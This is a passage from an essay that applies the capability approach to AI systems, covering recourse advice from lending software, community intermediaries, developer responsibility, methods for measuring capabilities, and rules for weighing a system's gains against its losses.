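An invented case shows what the first standard adds. Ruth and Tom work at the same warehouse for £12.50 an hour. Each earns £2,000 a month and applies to borrow £8,000 for a car. The lender's software refuses them both, with the same advice: "Raise your income by 10 per cent." The software would approve them at £2,200 a month.

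Ignoring tax, Ruth and Tom each need another 16 hours of work a month. The warehouse offers four-hour evening shifts. Ruth lives alone and takes one a week, so she has recourse. Tom doesn't, because he is raising two small children by himself, the nursery closes at six, he has no relatives nearby, and he can't find a childminder who works evenings.

As with the training places, the usual comparison shows no inequality. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien describe a proposal to measure the fairness of recourse by how far each group is, on average, from the point where the decision changes. Ruth and Tom are equally far from that point. Many methods also use a feature's distribution across the population to estimate how difficult it is to change, so they would give both applicants the same estimate.

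Some researchers instead build causal models, which rule out impossible advice such as gaining a degree without getting any older. Such a model could still miss Tom's difficulty, because working extra hours would raise his income and a higher income would change the decision. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien argue that advice can be causally possible yet too burdensome for someone to have a real opportunity to follow it. Social norms can have a similar effect, as when a woman's community would frown on her going back to college.

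Suppose Tom does find a babysitter, who charges £14 an hour. He earns an extra £200 a month and pays her £224. The software now approves him because it counts his income before childcare, even though he has £24 a month less to repay the loan with. So besides giving bad advice, the lender has used income as a sign of ability to repay without accounting for what people must spend to earn it.

The lender could offer more than one route:

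| Advice | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Earn £200 more a month | One evening shift a week | No childcare in the evenings |
| Pay off £600 of credit card debt | Three months, using the extra wages | A year, at £50 a month |
| Borrow £6,000 instead of £8,000 | Today | Today, if a cheaper car will get him to work |

Tom now has at least one option, and the lender didn't have to find out that he has children. This is a considerable advantage, because applicants may reasonably fear that a lender will use information about their families against them. Paying off the card would also reduce Tom's interest charges, so it would help him even if the lender refused him again.

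Of 60 recourse methods in a survey that Sullivan and Verreault-Julien cite, only 16 tried to make their recommendations diverse. Most methods that do this measure diversity by the mathematical distance between recommendations. This can produce a list in which every recommendation requires overtime, so Sullivan and Verreault-Julien want the recommendations to vary in the time and resources they require. They also warn that an overly long list can make it harder for people to act on any recommendation, and suggest testing how many options people can use.

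Their standards need two additions. First, the lender should say how long it will honour its advice, because a recommendation that takes a year to follow is worth little if the lender changes its software in the meantime. Second, the standards should take account of the harm that gaming the system can do to applicants themselves. If Ruth works extra shifts for one month, gets the loan and then stops, she may default, which would hurt her as well as the lender. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien are too relaxed about this, since they think that gaming is no problem from the user's point of view and that any reasons to prevent it concern other people's interests.

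They don't test their standards on real applicants. A lender could begin by contacting people six months after refusing them to ask which advice they tried and what stopped them. If it claims to offer recourse to everyone it refuses, it should count a person as having recourse only if they could follow at least one of its recommendations.

### People who help others use the technology

Someone at a debt advice charity might have told Tom about the credit card option even if the lender had not. The Australian report *Critical capabilities for inclusive AI*, which Dominique Carlon co-wrote, is about such intermediaries, which it calls "capability converters" because they turn a system's technical features into outcomes that a community cares about. They can be individuals, organisations, or places such as libraries and online forums. The "critical capabilities" of the title are knowledge, skills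 and literacies, which in Sen's terms are mostly personal conversion factors.

The researchers developed their framework by working with community, humanitarian, health, legal and learning organisations. The partners and collaborators of ADM+S's project *Critical Capabilities for Inclusive AI*, to which this work belongs, include the Australian Red Cross, the telecommunications company Telstra and a national association of people with HIV. (ADM+S is an Australian research centre for automated decision-making and society.)

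Carlon and McCosker (2025), in *From Principles to Practice*, divide intermediaries' work into translation, adaptation and care. A digital mentor might explain what a chatbot can and can't do, fit it into an office that still works on paper, and stay in touch so people trust her enough to ask for help. In their experience, intermediaries do best when they understand both the technology and the community. Carlon and McCosker also accept that a community may refuse a system, and they don't count refusal as a failure of inclusion.

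The same research programme studied a pilot in Dargo, a town of 105 people in the mountains of Victoria at risk from fires, floods and storms. The company WEO had a mapping platform that combined satellite data and AI. The Australian Red Cross reports in *WEO* that more than 45 residents joined workshops to redesign the platform. They wanted to know how to manage if the town was cut off for over two weeks, and where to get drinking water when the river was unsafe. Some of the platform's risk categories and labels didn't match how residents made decisions, so WEO simplified them. It also changed the navigation and added assembly points and healthcare locations to the map.

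The intermediary was a Red Cross worker who lived locally and dealt with residents, the company and his own organisation. The project also trained residents to help others with the platform. *Resilience by design* (2025), an evaluation of the pilot, recommends giving local leads more power over outreach, designing for people with different levels of digital skill, and discussing privacy early. It also recommends designing for collective use, which makes sense in a small town, where a resident who never opens the map may still benefit if her neighbours use it to plan.

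Dargo is a good example of an intermediary changing a product, but it is weaker evidence that the product improved people's capabilities. The Red Cross was closely involved in the pilot, and its account lists uses of the map, such as preparing for the bushfire season, but gives no figures on whether anyone was better prepared. The project also chose Dargo partly because residents were already mapping risks and leading their own recovery. A town without that experience might get much less from the same help.

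Intermediaries can supply skills, trust and local knowledge, but they can't remove some barriers, such as the lack of a phone signal or Tom's need for someone to look after his children. Residents asked for live information on road closures and warnings of mobile network congestion, but neither was technically feasible. A map that needs a connection may also fail in the kind of emergency it is for, and offline use was still being explored.

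ADM+S's *Community Learning for Inclusive AI* may provide evidence from other places. The project has ten community "AI Hubs" that support people at risk of digital exclusion, including older adults and people with disabilities. Its aims still include producing an evaluation framework and case studies. Until researchers produce them, the claim that intermediaries convert technical features into real opportunities remains plausible but largely untested.

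### Whether developers are responsible

A developer could object that this asks far too much of her. She didn't close the nursery, cut the bus service or create the stigma around an illness, and she can't fix any of it. Holding her responsible could even do harm, because developers who had to remove every barrier their users face would have an incentive to build only for people who face few.

The objection is right about the barriers themselves, but developers can and should still find out about them, and they are responsible for a design that works only where the barriers are absent. The lender didn't cause Tom's childcare problem, but it did decide to count his income before childcare costs and to send him a single piece of advice.

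*Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) separates the work of judging a system's tasks and goals by outside standards, such as human rights, from the work of building the system so that its data, training and model reflect those standards. Ratti thinks critics often blame one kind of work for failing to do the job of the other. The distinction helps to divide the responsibility, since an engineer can replace a misleading measure of illness, for example, but only someone with authority over a hospital can decide whether software should ration care there at all.

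Suppose the meal programme selects 1,000 patients, and 150 of them have no freezer or microwave. Four responses are possible, and they place obligations on different people.

| Response | What it would mean here | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Change the design | Send meals that keep at room temperature and need no heating | The company and its developers |
| Fund support | Buy microwaves and small freezers | The insurer or health service that pays for the programme, or a government |
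| Narrow the claim | Say that the programme serves patients with a working kitchen | Anyone who advertises, sells or publishes results about it |
| Do not deploy | Cancel or postpone the programme | The health service, or a regulator with the power to stop it |

Changing the design is the obvious choice when the product creates the barrier, as a timed test does for some blind jobseekers. It can also help with barriers that the developers didn't create. For example, plain packaging lets a patient with diabetes keep her illness private, even though the stigma remains.

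**Funding support** is mainly the duty of whoever has the money and has chosen to provide the service. Equipping the 150 patients at £200 each would cost £30,000, which may be reasonable for an insurer that expects to save on hospital treatment but impossible for a small charity. Equipment won't help someone in a hostel with nowhere to plug it in. When the same barrier obstructs many services, as poor public transport does, a government is better placed to remove it than separate companies each paying for taxis.

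**Narrowing the claim** costs almost nothing, so the objection doesn't apply to it. A company that can't help the 150 can stop saying that it helps all diabetics. This also protects patients, since a health service that believes the broader claim may end other care that the 150 need. But narrowing the claim is the least anyone can do, and it leaves these patients no better off than before.

Not deploying the software would usually be an overreaction if the 150 lose nothing, because cancelling the programme would deprive the other 850 without helping anyone. However, if the health service plans to pay for the meals by closing a dietitian's clinic that the 150 attend, it should keep the clinic open or drop the plan. A developer who knows about the closure can refuse to sell the software, but the health service makes the decision and bears most of the responsibility for it.

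With this many parties involved, each can shift responsibility to another, the company to the health service and the health service to the government. One remedy is to add a column to the table of conversion factors before launch, naming who will deal with each factor and who will pay. The health service could then see from any blanks which patients it can't yet promise to help.

The objection is weakest when the organisation deploying the system also controls the barrier. A private developer can fairly say that she doesn't run the buses, but a city council that closes its benefits office, moves applications online and sets the bus timetable can't say the same to a claimant who has no internet connection and can't reach the nearest library.

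## Measuring whether capabilities changed

Suppose the council puts computers in the library and runs a free bus there. A year later, 300 more people a month are applying for benefits online. Those people were evidently able to apply, but the council doesn't know which of the other residents could have. Some didn't need benefits, and others gave up at the login page.

A capability includes options that a person doesn't take, so her behaviour reveals only part of it. To tell whether a system changed what people can do, an evaluator also has to estimate what they could have done without it. If applications rise by 300 after the system is introduced, for example, the increase might have come from a factory closure.

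Bondi and colleagues endorsed no method of measurement for PACT, so a project team has to choose its own evidence.

| Evidence | At the library | What it can mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved functionings | Count completed applications | Unwillingness for inability, and the reverse |
| Direct questions | Ask residents whether they could apply if they needed to | Low expectations or a misread question for a real limit |
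| Observed barriers | Watch residents try to apply, and check the bus times | An obstacle for an impossibility, when a neighbour would help |
| Simulation | Model the residents and predict what the bus will do | The modeller's assumptions for findings |

### Records of who gets a service

Most organisations begin with records they already hold, and much depends on which record they choose. The best-known example is American health-risk software that used spending as a stand-in for illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined this commercial algorithm, whose scores health systems used to find people with complex needs and offer them additional help. Algorithms of this kind affected millions of patients.

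Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those receiving the additional help. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the software's bias against them would raise their share to 46.5 per cent. The higher figure is a calculation, not a count from a hospital that had changed its software. They also tried several other prediction targets and, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, judged each by how far it reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients compared with White patients who had the same score.

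Replacing cost with health need would therefore improve the choice of who gets help, but it still wouldn't measure capability. A count of chronic conditions describes how ill a patient is, and enrolment in a programme is a service she receives, but neither shows what she can do as a result. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, such programmes are based on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. A very sick patient who can't take time off work for appointments may benefit less than a healthier one who can. To find out which of them benefited more, the hospital would have to follow both after enrolment and learn whether they could see a nurse when they needed to, manage their medicines or go back to work.

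### Asking why people don't do something

Household surveys have the same problem as hospital records, since they mostly record what people have and do. Anand, Hunter and colleagues (2009), in *The Development of Capability Indicators*, tried to write survey questions about what people *could* do. They went through Nussbaum's list phrase by phrase and found or wrote questions to match, borrowing from the British Household Panel Survey where they could. The questionnaire had more than 60 indicators and took about 20 minutes to complete. The polling company YouGov put it to an online panel in the United Kingdom in February 2005 and supplied 1,048 responses.

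The best questions ask people who don't do something why they don't. Anand and colleagues scored each answer 1 if the person seemed to have the capability and 0 if not.

| Question | Scored as able | Scored as unable |
|---|---|---|
| Do you eat fresh meat, chicken or fish at least twice a week? | Yes; no, I'm vegetarian; no, I don't like it that often; no, I have no time to prepare it | No, I can't afford to |
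| Do you normally have a week's holiday away from home each year? | Yes; no, I didn't want to; no, I lack the time | No, I lack the money |
| Does anything prevent you from moving home? | No; yes, family responsibilities or schooling; yes, the council would be unlikely to rehouse me | Yes, I lack the money |

A vegetarian and someone who can't afford chicken both eat none, but they would answer the first question differently. Any organisation could use this method by asking people who stopped using its chatbot why they stopped.

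But only a lack of money counts as a barrier in this scoring. A tenant whom the council won't rehouse counts as able to move, and a father who works two jobs counts as able to take a holiday. Lack of time is sometimes a choice, but it may limit a single parent as much as poverty does. Anand and colleagues collected the reasons, so another analyst could score them differently. Evaluators should publish both the reasons and the scoring so that others can do this.

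Many of the other questions don't separate ability from choice. They cover how often people use their imagination, whether anyone has ever assaulted them, and how safe they feel walking alone after dark. An analyst has to infer capabilities from these answers about functionings, past events and feelings.

To see whether the indicators captured anything important, Anand and colleagues compared them with people's satisfaction with their lives. They dropped the weakest predictors one at a time until 17 remained, covering many parts of life. Together with two questions about work, these 17 accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in satisfaction among 778 respondents. Having a useful role, having a plan for one's life and not feeling worthless went with higher satisfaction among both men and women, while adequate housing did so only among women.

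This is decent evidence that the questions concern things people care about, but weaker evidence that they measure capability. As Anand and colleagues acknowledge, some of the questions came from research on mental health, so they partly measure satisfaction itself. Adaptive preferences also make satisfaction an awkward check. If deprived people have learned to be content, an accurate measure of their deprivation will predict their satisfaction badly. Anand and colleagues reply that changes in capabilities will still show up as changes in satisfaction unless people adapt instantly and completely. But an evaluator should be cautious about using satisfaction as a check, because people in their study who expected racial discrimination in future job searches were slightly *more* satisfied than otherwise similar people who didn't. Anand and colleagues suggest that these people may have been comparing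 their lives with their own past, or with the lives of relatives in another country.

The survey also ran only once, so it compares people with each other and can't show whether anyone's capabilities changed.

### Asking people what they can do

The other approach is to ask people directly what they are able to do. ICECAP-A is a short British questionnaire about five areas of life: stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. For each area, people choose one of four levels, from full capability to none. According to *Measuring What Matters*, ICECAP-A's developers chose these areas after qualitative research with representative groups, whereas experts chose the areas for a rival questionnaire with 64 questions.

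It isn't obvious that people answer a question about what they can do any differently from one about what they do. Al‐Janabi (2017), in *Do capability and functioning differ?*, put both questions to 943 people in the United Kingdom, relatives of patients who had had meningitis. They gave 4,637 pairs of answers:

- In 86 per cent, capability and functioning were at the same level.
- In 12 per cent, capability was higher.
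- In 2 per cent, functioning was higher, which is logically impossible.

About a third of those who answered every question reported a higher capability than functioning in at least one area, most often achievement and least often attachment.

Answers about functionings and capabilities agreed six times out of seven, but substituting one for the other is still risky because disagreements were more common in some groups. People with and without degrees reported very similar functionings, but those with degrees reported higher capabilities. An evaluator who measured only functionings would have found almost no inequality between them. Graduates may have more options they choose not to take, or they may be better at telling the two questions apart. Al‐Janabi can't say which, and he notes that printing the questions side by side may have drawn attention to the difference.

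Al-Janabi also didn't ask people why they did less than they could. This matters most for those in poor health, who were more likely than healthy people to report a gap in all five areas. Some may have chosen a quieter life, but he thinks others may have been reporting what they could do before they fell ill, or might do again. On Sen's account, illness is a conversion factor, and someone it keeps at home doesn't currently have the capability to go out, even if she still feels able to.

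Most people can at least understand the questions. Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues (2013), in *Can capabilities be self-reported?*, asked 34 people to think aloud while they filled in ICECAP-A and a standard health questionnaire. Of the 170 answers about capability, 6 contained an error and people struggled with another 10. Problems were about as common on the health questionnaire, with 12 errors and 3 struggles in 204 answers. One man didn't understand the word "can" in a question about love and friendship. He wondered whether it meant that he was worthy of them, and ended up reporting how much love and friendship he had. A pensioner whose exams were long past found it awkward to answer whether they could "achieve and progress".

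Two further problems make change hard to measure. In *response shift*, an experience such as an illness alters the standards by which people judge their lives, so the same answer can mean different things before and after it. Answers also vary by chance. Al-Janabi, Flynn and colleagues (2014), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Capability Measurement in the UK General Population*, gave people ICECAP-A twice, two weeks apart, and found only moderate consistency, somewhat less than for questions about health. If a few users of a new service move up one level, the service may not be the cause.

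ICECAP-A is probably too broad for most AI projects. A better interview tool might help someone find work without changing how "settled and secure" she feels in general. The review *Measuring capabilities in health and physical activity promotion* found eleven questionnaires from 2008 to 2020. Most were adaptations of two originals, and none covered every capability related to health. A project team will usually have to write its own questions about the capabilities its participants chose, and test them on a few people first.

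### CARE and the three search tools

*CARE*, a framework concerning information about sexual and reproductive health, is the most direct attempt to measure how AI tools affect people's capabilities. Its two parts, or "lenses", run through the same chain in opposite directions.

With the *normative design lens*, the researchers work backward from well-being, which they define as reproductive freedom. They first identify what people would do if they had it, such as making an informed decision about contraception. They then identify which capabilities this requires and which conversion factors stand in the way, such as stigma or trouble understanding medical language. They conclude that a tool should provide plain language, sources that people can check, and wording that doesn't shame anyone.

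The *evaluation lens* starts with an existing tool. An evaluator examines the tool as a resource, then the conditions that affect how far people can use it, the capabilities that result, what people actually do, and the effect on their well-being.

To get from Nussbaum's list to something they could test, the researchers took 369 common questions from Bedsider, a birth control website where experts had answered them. They sorted the questions into 11 categories and matched each category to some of Nussbaum's capabilities. Four categories were enough to cover all the capabilities they had selected, so they took one question from each:

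- How long does an IUD last? (An IUD is a contraceptive device that sits in the womb.)
- Can I get pregnant on my period?
- Does birth control cause depression?
- My partner can feel my IUD strings, so what do I do?

The twelve participants, aged 18 to 62, were nine women, two men and one non-binary person. The researchers gave each person one of four questions, so three people worked on each. Participants researched their question with three tools, in any order and for up to ten minutes each. The tools were Layla's Got You, a sexual health chatbot that gives stock answers when it recognises a keyword; ChatGPT, running the small model GPT-4o mini; and Google Search. Participants shared their screens over Zoom, summarised what they had learned from each tool, assessed it against the relevant capabilities and then gave a short interview. Each session took about an hour. Three researchers coded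 the transcripts and linked the patterns they found to the list of capabilities.

Their main finding is that the same design feature expanded capabilities for some people and constrained them for others.

| Feature | Where it helped | Where it got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Google lists results by source | The non-binary participant could choose sites that openly support people like them | Another participant found so many statements too much effort to understand |
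| ChatGPT gives one confident answer | One man got a readable summary that he could partly act on | A woman believed it because of its confidence, while knowing she shouldn't |
| Layla's Got You has a welcoming style | One woman felt that women had made it to empower others | The repeated stock answers frustrated people who had expected more |
| Layla's Got You refers people to a doctor | One woman trusted it more for this | Another said she would ignore the advice in an urgent situation and try a different site |

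These opposite effects could cancel out in an average, so *CARE* makes a strong case for looking at results person by person.

The study is much less convincing as a measurement of capabilities. The words "expanded" and "constrained" imply a change, but the researchers didn't establish what participants could do at the start. They only compared the tools with each other, and even that comparison is uncertain because anyone who found the answer with the first tool already knew it when they opened the second.

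Some of the effects they recorded aren't changes in capability. They count frustration with a repetitive chatbot as a constraint on the capability for emotions. When a man said he had to approach the subject "from the third person" because he couldn't use an IUD, they counted this as a constraint on his bodily integrity, although he had lost no control over his body. Their table defines control over one's environment in terms of access to health services and legal rights, such as obtaining affordable birth control. In the results, however, they say Google expands this capability by letting people choose which link to open. That choice is a benefit, but someone who has it may still be unable to pay for contraception.

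The researchers chose the list themselves, using eight of Nussbaum's ten capabilities and leaving out play and other species. Yet they describe play in this context as the ability to experience pleasure and intimacy safely, which many people would consider central to sexual health. For the Women's Capabilities Index in Malawi, by contrast, researchers held focus groups with women about what makes a good life and grouped their answers into six dimensions. *Setting the Weights* explains that they counted everything the women valued and added no judgement of their own. *CARE* allows for this approach and recommends that future researchers discuss the list with local communities.

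The choice of questions also makes the tools' effects look more like a matter of knowledge than they might be in practice. The untested categories include "cost and insurance" and "emergency contraception and abortion", where money and the law determine what a person can do with good information.

The study had twelve participants, all highly educated and in the United States, so it can't show how common any effect is or what caused it. *CARE* attributes differences between participants to professional background, gender identity and familiarity with AI. But the only non-binary participant also gave the lowest rating for their own knowledge of AI, 1 out of 5, so their scepticism about ChatGPT could come from their gender identity, their unfamiliarity with AI, or neither. The paper presents this participant and the woman who trusted the chatbot's confidence as reacting in opposite ways to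 the same response. But the non-binary participant had asked ChatGPT for statistics and received links to studies, so the two may not have seen the same answer.

The paper overstates how much ordinary evaluation would miss. It asserts that all three tools would pass conventional tests of usability and accuracy but gives no scores, and a chatbot that repeated the same reply until people gave up would probably do badly in a usability test. The researchers could have used the experts' answers on Bedsider to check whether participants ended up with correct information, but they don't report doing so. An ordinary test would still miss confident answers that users like and don't check.

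The researchers didn't contact the participants again, so they don't know whether anyone later made a better decision, spoke to a partner or saw a doctor. Most participants had no immediate reason to, since they were researching a question that somebody else had given them. The findings about particular tools will date quickly, because GPT-4o mini is from 2024. The study is most useful as a pilot, because it lists effects that a larger study could look for in people who need the answer.

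### Simulating homelessness policy in Barcelona

A modeller can give simulated people options that none of them take. *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (Aguilera, Osman and Curto, 2025) proposes a simulation for comparing policies on homelessness in Barcelona, where the number of people sleeping rough rose from 658 in 2008 to 1,063 in 2022. It would be an agent-based model, a computer program in which many simulated people make their own decisions and affect each other. Policymakers could use it to test a law before enacting it.

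Each simulated person would decide what to do by means of a *Markov decision process*, a formal model of choices over time. Aguilera and colleagues match its parts to the capability approach:

| Part of the model | What it represents |
|---|---|
| State | A person's resources, characteristics, needs and values |
| Transition probabilities (how likely an action is to lead to a given state) | Conversion factors |
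| Possible actions | Capabilities |
| Impossible actions | Capabilities the person lacks |
| The action taken | A functioning |
| Rewards | How well the action meets urgent needs and long-term values |

They work through one small example in which two homeless people are ill and both want to be healthy. Only one is on the city's register of residents, so the law bars the other from primary health care. Seeing a doctor leads to better health and a reward of +10, while going without leads to worse health and a reward of −10. The registered person has both options and sees a doctor, while the unregistered person can only go without.

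If the registered person distrusts doctors so much that she stays away, both people end up ill, and a count of appointments would be the same for both. The model still records that she had an option he lacked.

However, the result of the example follows entirely from Aguilera and colleagues' assumptions that medical care always works and that the law always keeps unregistered people out. Suppose the city changes the law, but four in ten of those who try to see a doctor still fail because of paperwork and hostile receptionists. The expected reward from trying is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2, which is much better than −10 but far below the registered person's 10. The value of the reform depends on the share of people who succeed, which someone can only learn by finding out what happened to those who tried.

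Stakeholders had already given advice when the paper was written. Someone at the charity Arrels Fundació shared a proposed law on homelessness, and someone at Salut Sense Llar, an organisation of doctors who treat homeless people, helped identify the main problems. Academics in human development commented on the proposal. Aguilera and colleagues planned to build the simulated population from anonymised data that charities collect, set the simulated people's priorities partly from published interviews, and show the model to charities and experts in focus groups. They don't report that any homeless person had helped design the model.

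Aguilera and colleagues do not report running the simulation. Their example has two people, two actions and no uncertainty, so a reader can check the calculation by hand. They present the work as a plan and had not yet validated any of it. They could validate a finished model by giving it data from a city that has already opened its clinics to unregistered people, then comparing its predictions with how many of those people went to the clinics. Even an accurate prediction would leave some doubt, because two models can predict the same behaviour but differ in which options they represent people as having turned down.

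At least for now, simulations may be more useful for testing other methods. Aguilera and colleagues cite CAPMOD, a simulated society that Florian Chávez-Juárez and Jaya Krishnakumar published in 2021 to evaluate statistical estimates of capabilities. Because the researcher knows exactly what each simulated person could have done, she can give a statistical method only the data a real survey would collect and check how close its estimates come to the truth.

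### A study that an employment agency could run

An organisation with a modest budget can combine several of these methods. One example is the employment agency that plans to replace its recruiter with an automated interview tool. Its jobseekers have said they want to be able to compete for office jobs with hours they can work. The agency would separately measure any other capabilities they chose, since combining them into one verdict creates its own problems.

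Before anything changes, an interviewer sets a baseline by asking each jobseeker whether she put herself forward for such a job in the past month. If she didn't, the interviewer asks whether she could have, and what stopped her or why she chose not to. Staff check the answers against the vacancies and watch a sample of people try the tool. The agency counts someone as able if she put herself forward, or if she says she could have and staff find no barrier. Two weeks later, still before the change, it asks some people the same questions again to learn how much answers vary without the change.

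**Comparison group.** The agency takes a trial licence instead of a full contract and randomly assigns 200 jobseekers to the tool and 200 to the recruiter. If the job market improves, it should improve for both groups. But the groups compete for the same jobs, so the tool's users may get jobs that would otherwise have gone to the other group. An agency with many branches could avoid most of this problem by randomly assigning whole branches to the tool or the recruiter.

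**Disaggregation by conversion factor.** At the baseline interview, the agency records a few conditions that its jobseekers say matter, such as being free only during school hours, using a screen reader or having no private place to record a video. It then compares results between people with and without each condition. It should keep the list short, because with twenty groups, one will probably look worse off by chance.

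At a follow-up six months later, the interviewer asks the same questions and also asks people how they now judge their situation before the trial. If this differs from what they said at the time, their standards may have shifted. The agency has to look hard for people who have dropped out, because those the tool failed are likely to be among them. It also has to report how many it couldn't find.

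The results might look like this (the figures are invented, and the two groups start out equal):

| Share able to compete for a suitable job | Before | Recruiter, after six months | Tool, after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to work other hours (160 in each group) | 50% | 55% | 65% |
| Free only in school hours (40 in each group) | 40% | 45% | 25% |
| Everyone (200 in each group) | 48% | 53% | 57% |

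Overall, the tool does four percentage points better than the recruiter. Among people who can work only in school hours, it does 20 points worse, leaving 10 of them able to compete instead of 18. Without the comparison group, the agency would have put their loss at 15 points, because it wouldn't have known that they would have gained 5 with the recruiter.

With only 40 such people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly zero to 40 points. With 100 in each group, it would narrow to about 7 to 33. The agency should therefore recruit extra people from the groups it has most reason to worry about, and weight the overall figures to correct for their overrepresentation.

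Before the trial, the agency publishes a rule for deciding whether the tool has failed. One reasonable rule is that the tool fails if, in any listed group, the share of people able to compete is at least ten percentage points lower with the tool than with the recruiter. It also fails if no group does better with it, because the agency would have no reason to buy it. The tool in the table fails on the first condition, despite its better average. If a group is too small for a clear result, the agency hasn't shown that the tool is safe for those people and should keep the recruiter available to them.

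Interviewing 400 people twice, for fifteen minutes each time, takes 200 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time. The checks and the search for people who have moved on take longer still. An agency that can afford to replace its recruiter can probably pay for this. A small charity may have to settle for thirty longer interviews and a few home visits. These can show that a tool shuts some people out, but not how many.

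## Weighing gains against losses, and the charge of vagueness

The employment agency in the last example measured one capability and said in advance how large a loss would count as failure. But many systems expand some capabilities and reduce others, or help one group and harm another. An assessor then needs a rule for combining the results, and critics of the capability approach have long complained that it doesn't supply one.

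### Four rules and a housing estate

Suppose a council owns an estate with 1,000 residents. It buys software that reads health and housing records and decides who gets a visit from a nurse and who should move to a drier flat. Tenants used to be able to contest a move at a hearing, but the council abolishes the hearings because they cause delays. The residents have chosen three of Nussbaum's capabilities and agreed on a threshold for each. A year later, the council counts how many people are above each one. (The figures are invented, and assume that nothing else caused the changes.)

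| Capability | Above the threshold before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily health | 540 | 660 | +12 points |
| Control over one's environment | 700 | 620 | −8 points |
| Affiliation | 800 | 810 | +1 point |

The most cautious rule accepts only changes that make no dimension worse. This produces a *partial ordering*, which ranks some outcomes above others but leaves many pairs unranked. Its advantage is that it requires no weights, since an outcome that is better on one dimension and no worse on any other is better however the dimensions are weighted.

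Under this rule, the council must reject the software because control fell by 8 points. The ordering alone does not rank life with the software against life without it. The rejection comes from a further decision to change nothing without a clear improvement, which suits the 460 residents who were below the threshold for health less well than it suits people who are content with things as they are.

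All three figures could rise even if some people had lost something. A 12-point rise in health could mean that 120 people rose above the threshold, or that 150 rose and 30 fell. Bondi and colleagues give a real example from American employment figures for December 2020. The country lost 140,000 jobs overall, but women lost 156,000 while men gained 16,000. An assessor could avoid this problem by applying the rule to each person separately, but very few policies for 1,000 people would then pass.

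Nussbaum sets a minimum level for every capability, and a gain in one can't cancel a shortfall in another. The council has therefore wronged the tenants it pushed below the threshold for control, and can't justify this by pointing to their neighbours' better health. But it was already failing the residents below the threshold for health, and without the software there would be 120 more of them. By Nussbaum's standard, the situation is unjust with or without the software, and the thresholds alone don't settle which is worse.

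They do give the council a reason to look for a third option. If it kept the software but restored the hearings, and the delays reduced the gain in health by 2 points, the changes would be +10, 0 and +1. Judged on these totals alone, that option would satisfy even the most cautious rule.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Nussbaum doesn't say what justice requires once everyone is above her thresholds. A simple count of people below a threshold also ignores how far below it they are, so a council that wanted good figures could concentrate on residents who were just short of it. Pogge notes that a theorist can give large shortfalls disproportionate weight. If ten tenants on one estate each fall one unit short, and a single tenant on another falls ten units short, the total shortfall is 10 on both estates. Squaring each shortfall before adding gives 10 for the first estate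 and 100 for the second.

A council that gives *priority to the worst off* needs to know who gained and who lost, which the table doesn't show. It should keep the software if the residents whose health improved had been below all three thresholds and the tenants who lost control were doing well in other respects. If those tenants were already ill and isolated, it should not.

The council also has to decide who is worst off. It may have to rank a healthy tenant whom it can move against her will and a sick tenant who can refuse to move. This requires comparing health with control, so the council needs something like weights after all. Counting how many thresholds each person misses would treat the three capabilities as equally important.

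The rule also doesn't settle how much priority the worst off should have. In its strictest form, the smallest gain for the person at the bottom outweighs any loss to people above her. In milder forms, her gains count for more than other people's, and someone has to decide how much more.

The remaining rule is to give each capability a *weight* and add up the weighted changes. With equal weights, the estate's score is (12 − 8 + 1) ÷ 3, or about +1.7. With weights of 0.3 for health, 0.6 for control and 0.1 for affiliation, it is 3.6 − 4.8 + 0.1, or −1.1. The software's effects are the same in both calculations, but the council would keep it under the equal weights and scrap it under the unequal ones.

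If affiliation keeps its weight of 0.1, the score turns negative once the weight on control passes about 0.55, which is roughly one and a half times the weight on health. The council should publish this break-even point along with the score so that residents can see how much more they would have to value control than health to reject the software.

Even with equal weights, the score depends on how the assessor divides up the list. If she splits health into physical and mental health, and both rise by 12 points, the score goes from +1.7 to about +4.3. The Human Development Index also gives equal weight to its three dimensions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen thought the index was crude, but the economist Mahbub ul Haq persuaded him that a single number could compete with national income for public attention. Attracting public attention is a good reason to publish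 an index, but not to use it to decide whether tenants keep their hearings.

Some economists would weight each capability by how much it contributes to people's life satisfaction. This treats capabilities as means to happiness, and adaptive preferences can distort the results. If tenants who have never won an argument with the council no longer care about hearings, control will get a low weight.

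Another problem with fixed weights is that the value of one capability can depend on another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, other capabilities are worth very little to someone who has no food. On the estate, a hearing is of little use to a tenant who is too ill to attend. The council made hearings more valuable to tenants by improving their health, but it abolished the hearings at the same time.

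### Letting residents settle the weights

Bondi and colleagues want affected people to decide how to handle such conflicts, but they are wary of a simple vote. In their example, most of a community favours building a heavily polluting factory near a river, while the people who live at the site object that it would ruin their quality of life. They argue that each person's capabilities matter for their own sake, and that nobody should lose a basic entitlement to raise the total. A majority could also override a minority on the estate, where most tenants may never need a hearing and would readily vote to abolish hearings.

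Votes can also fail to produce a stable answer. Suppose the residents divide into three equal groups:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older tenants | Software alone | Software with hearings | No software |
| Families | Software with hearings | No software | Software alone |
| Private renters | No software | Software alone | Software with hearings |

Two-thirds of residents prefer the software alone to the software with hearings. Two-thirds prefer the software with hearings to no software, and two-thirds prefer no software to the software alone. Every option therefore loses to another, and if residents vote on two options at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

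In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved the much more general result that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Bondi and colleagues mention the theorem but don't think it rules out good systems in practice. This seems right, since people who talk to each other may change their rankings, discover a new option or learn how much a decision matters to somebody else.

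They recommend moderated discussion that aims at *overlapping consensus*, Rawls's term for agreement among people who hold different values and agree for different reasons. One tenant may want hearings because she distrusts the council, and another because he expects the software to make mistakes. They can support the same policy without agreeing about the council.

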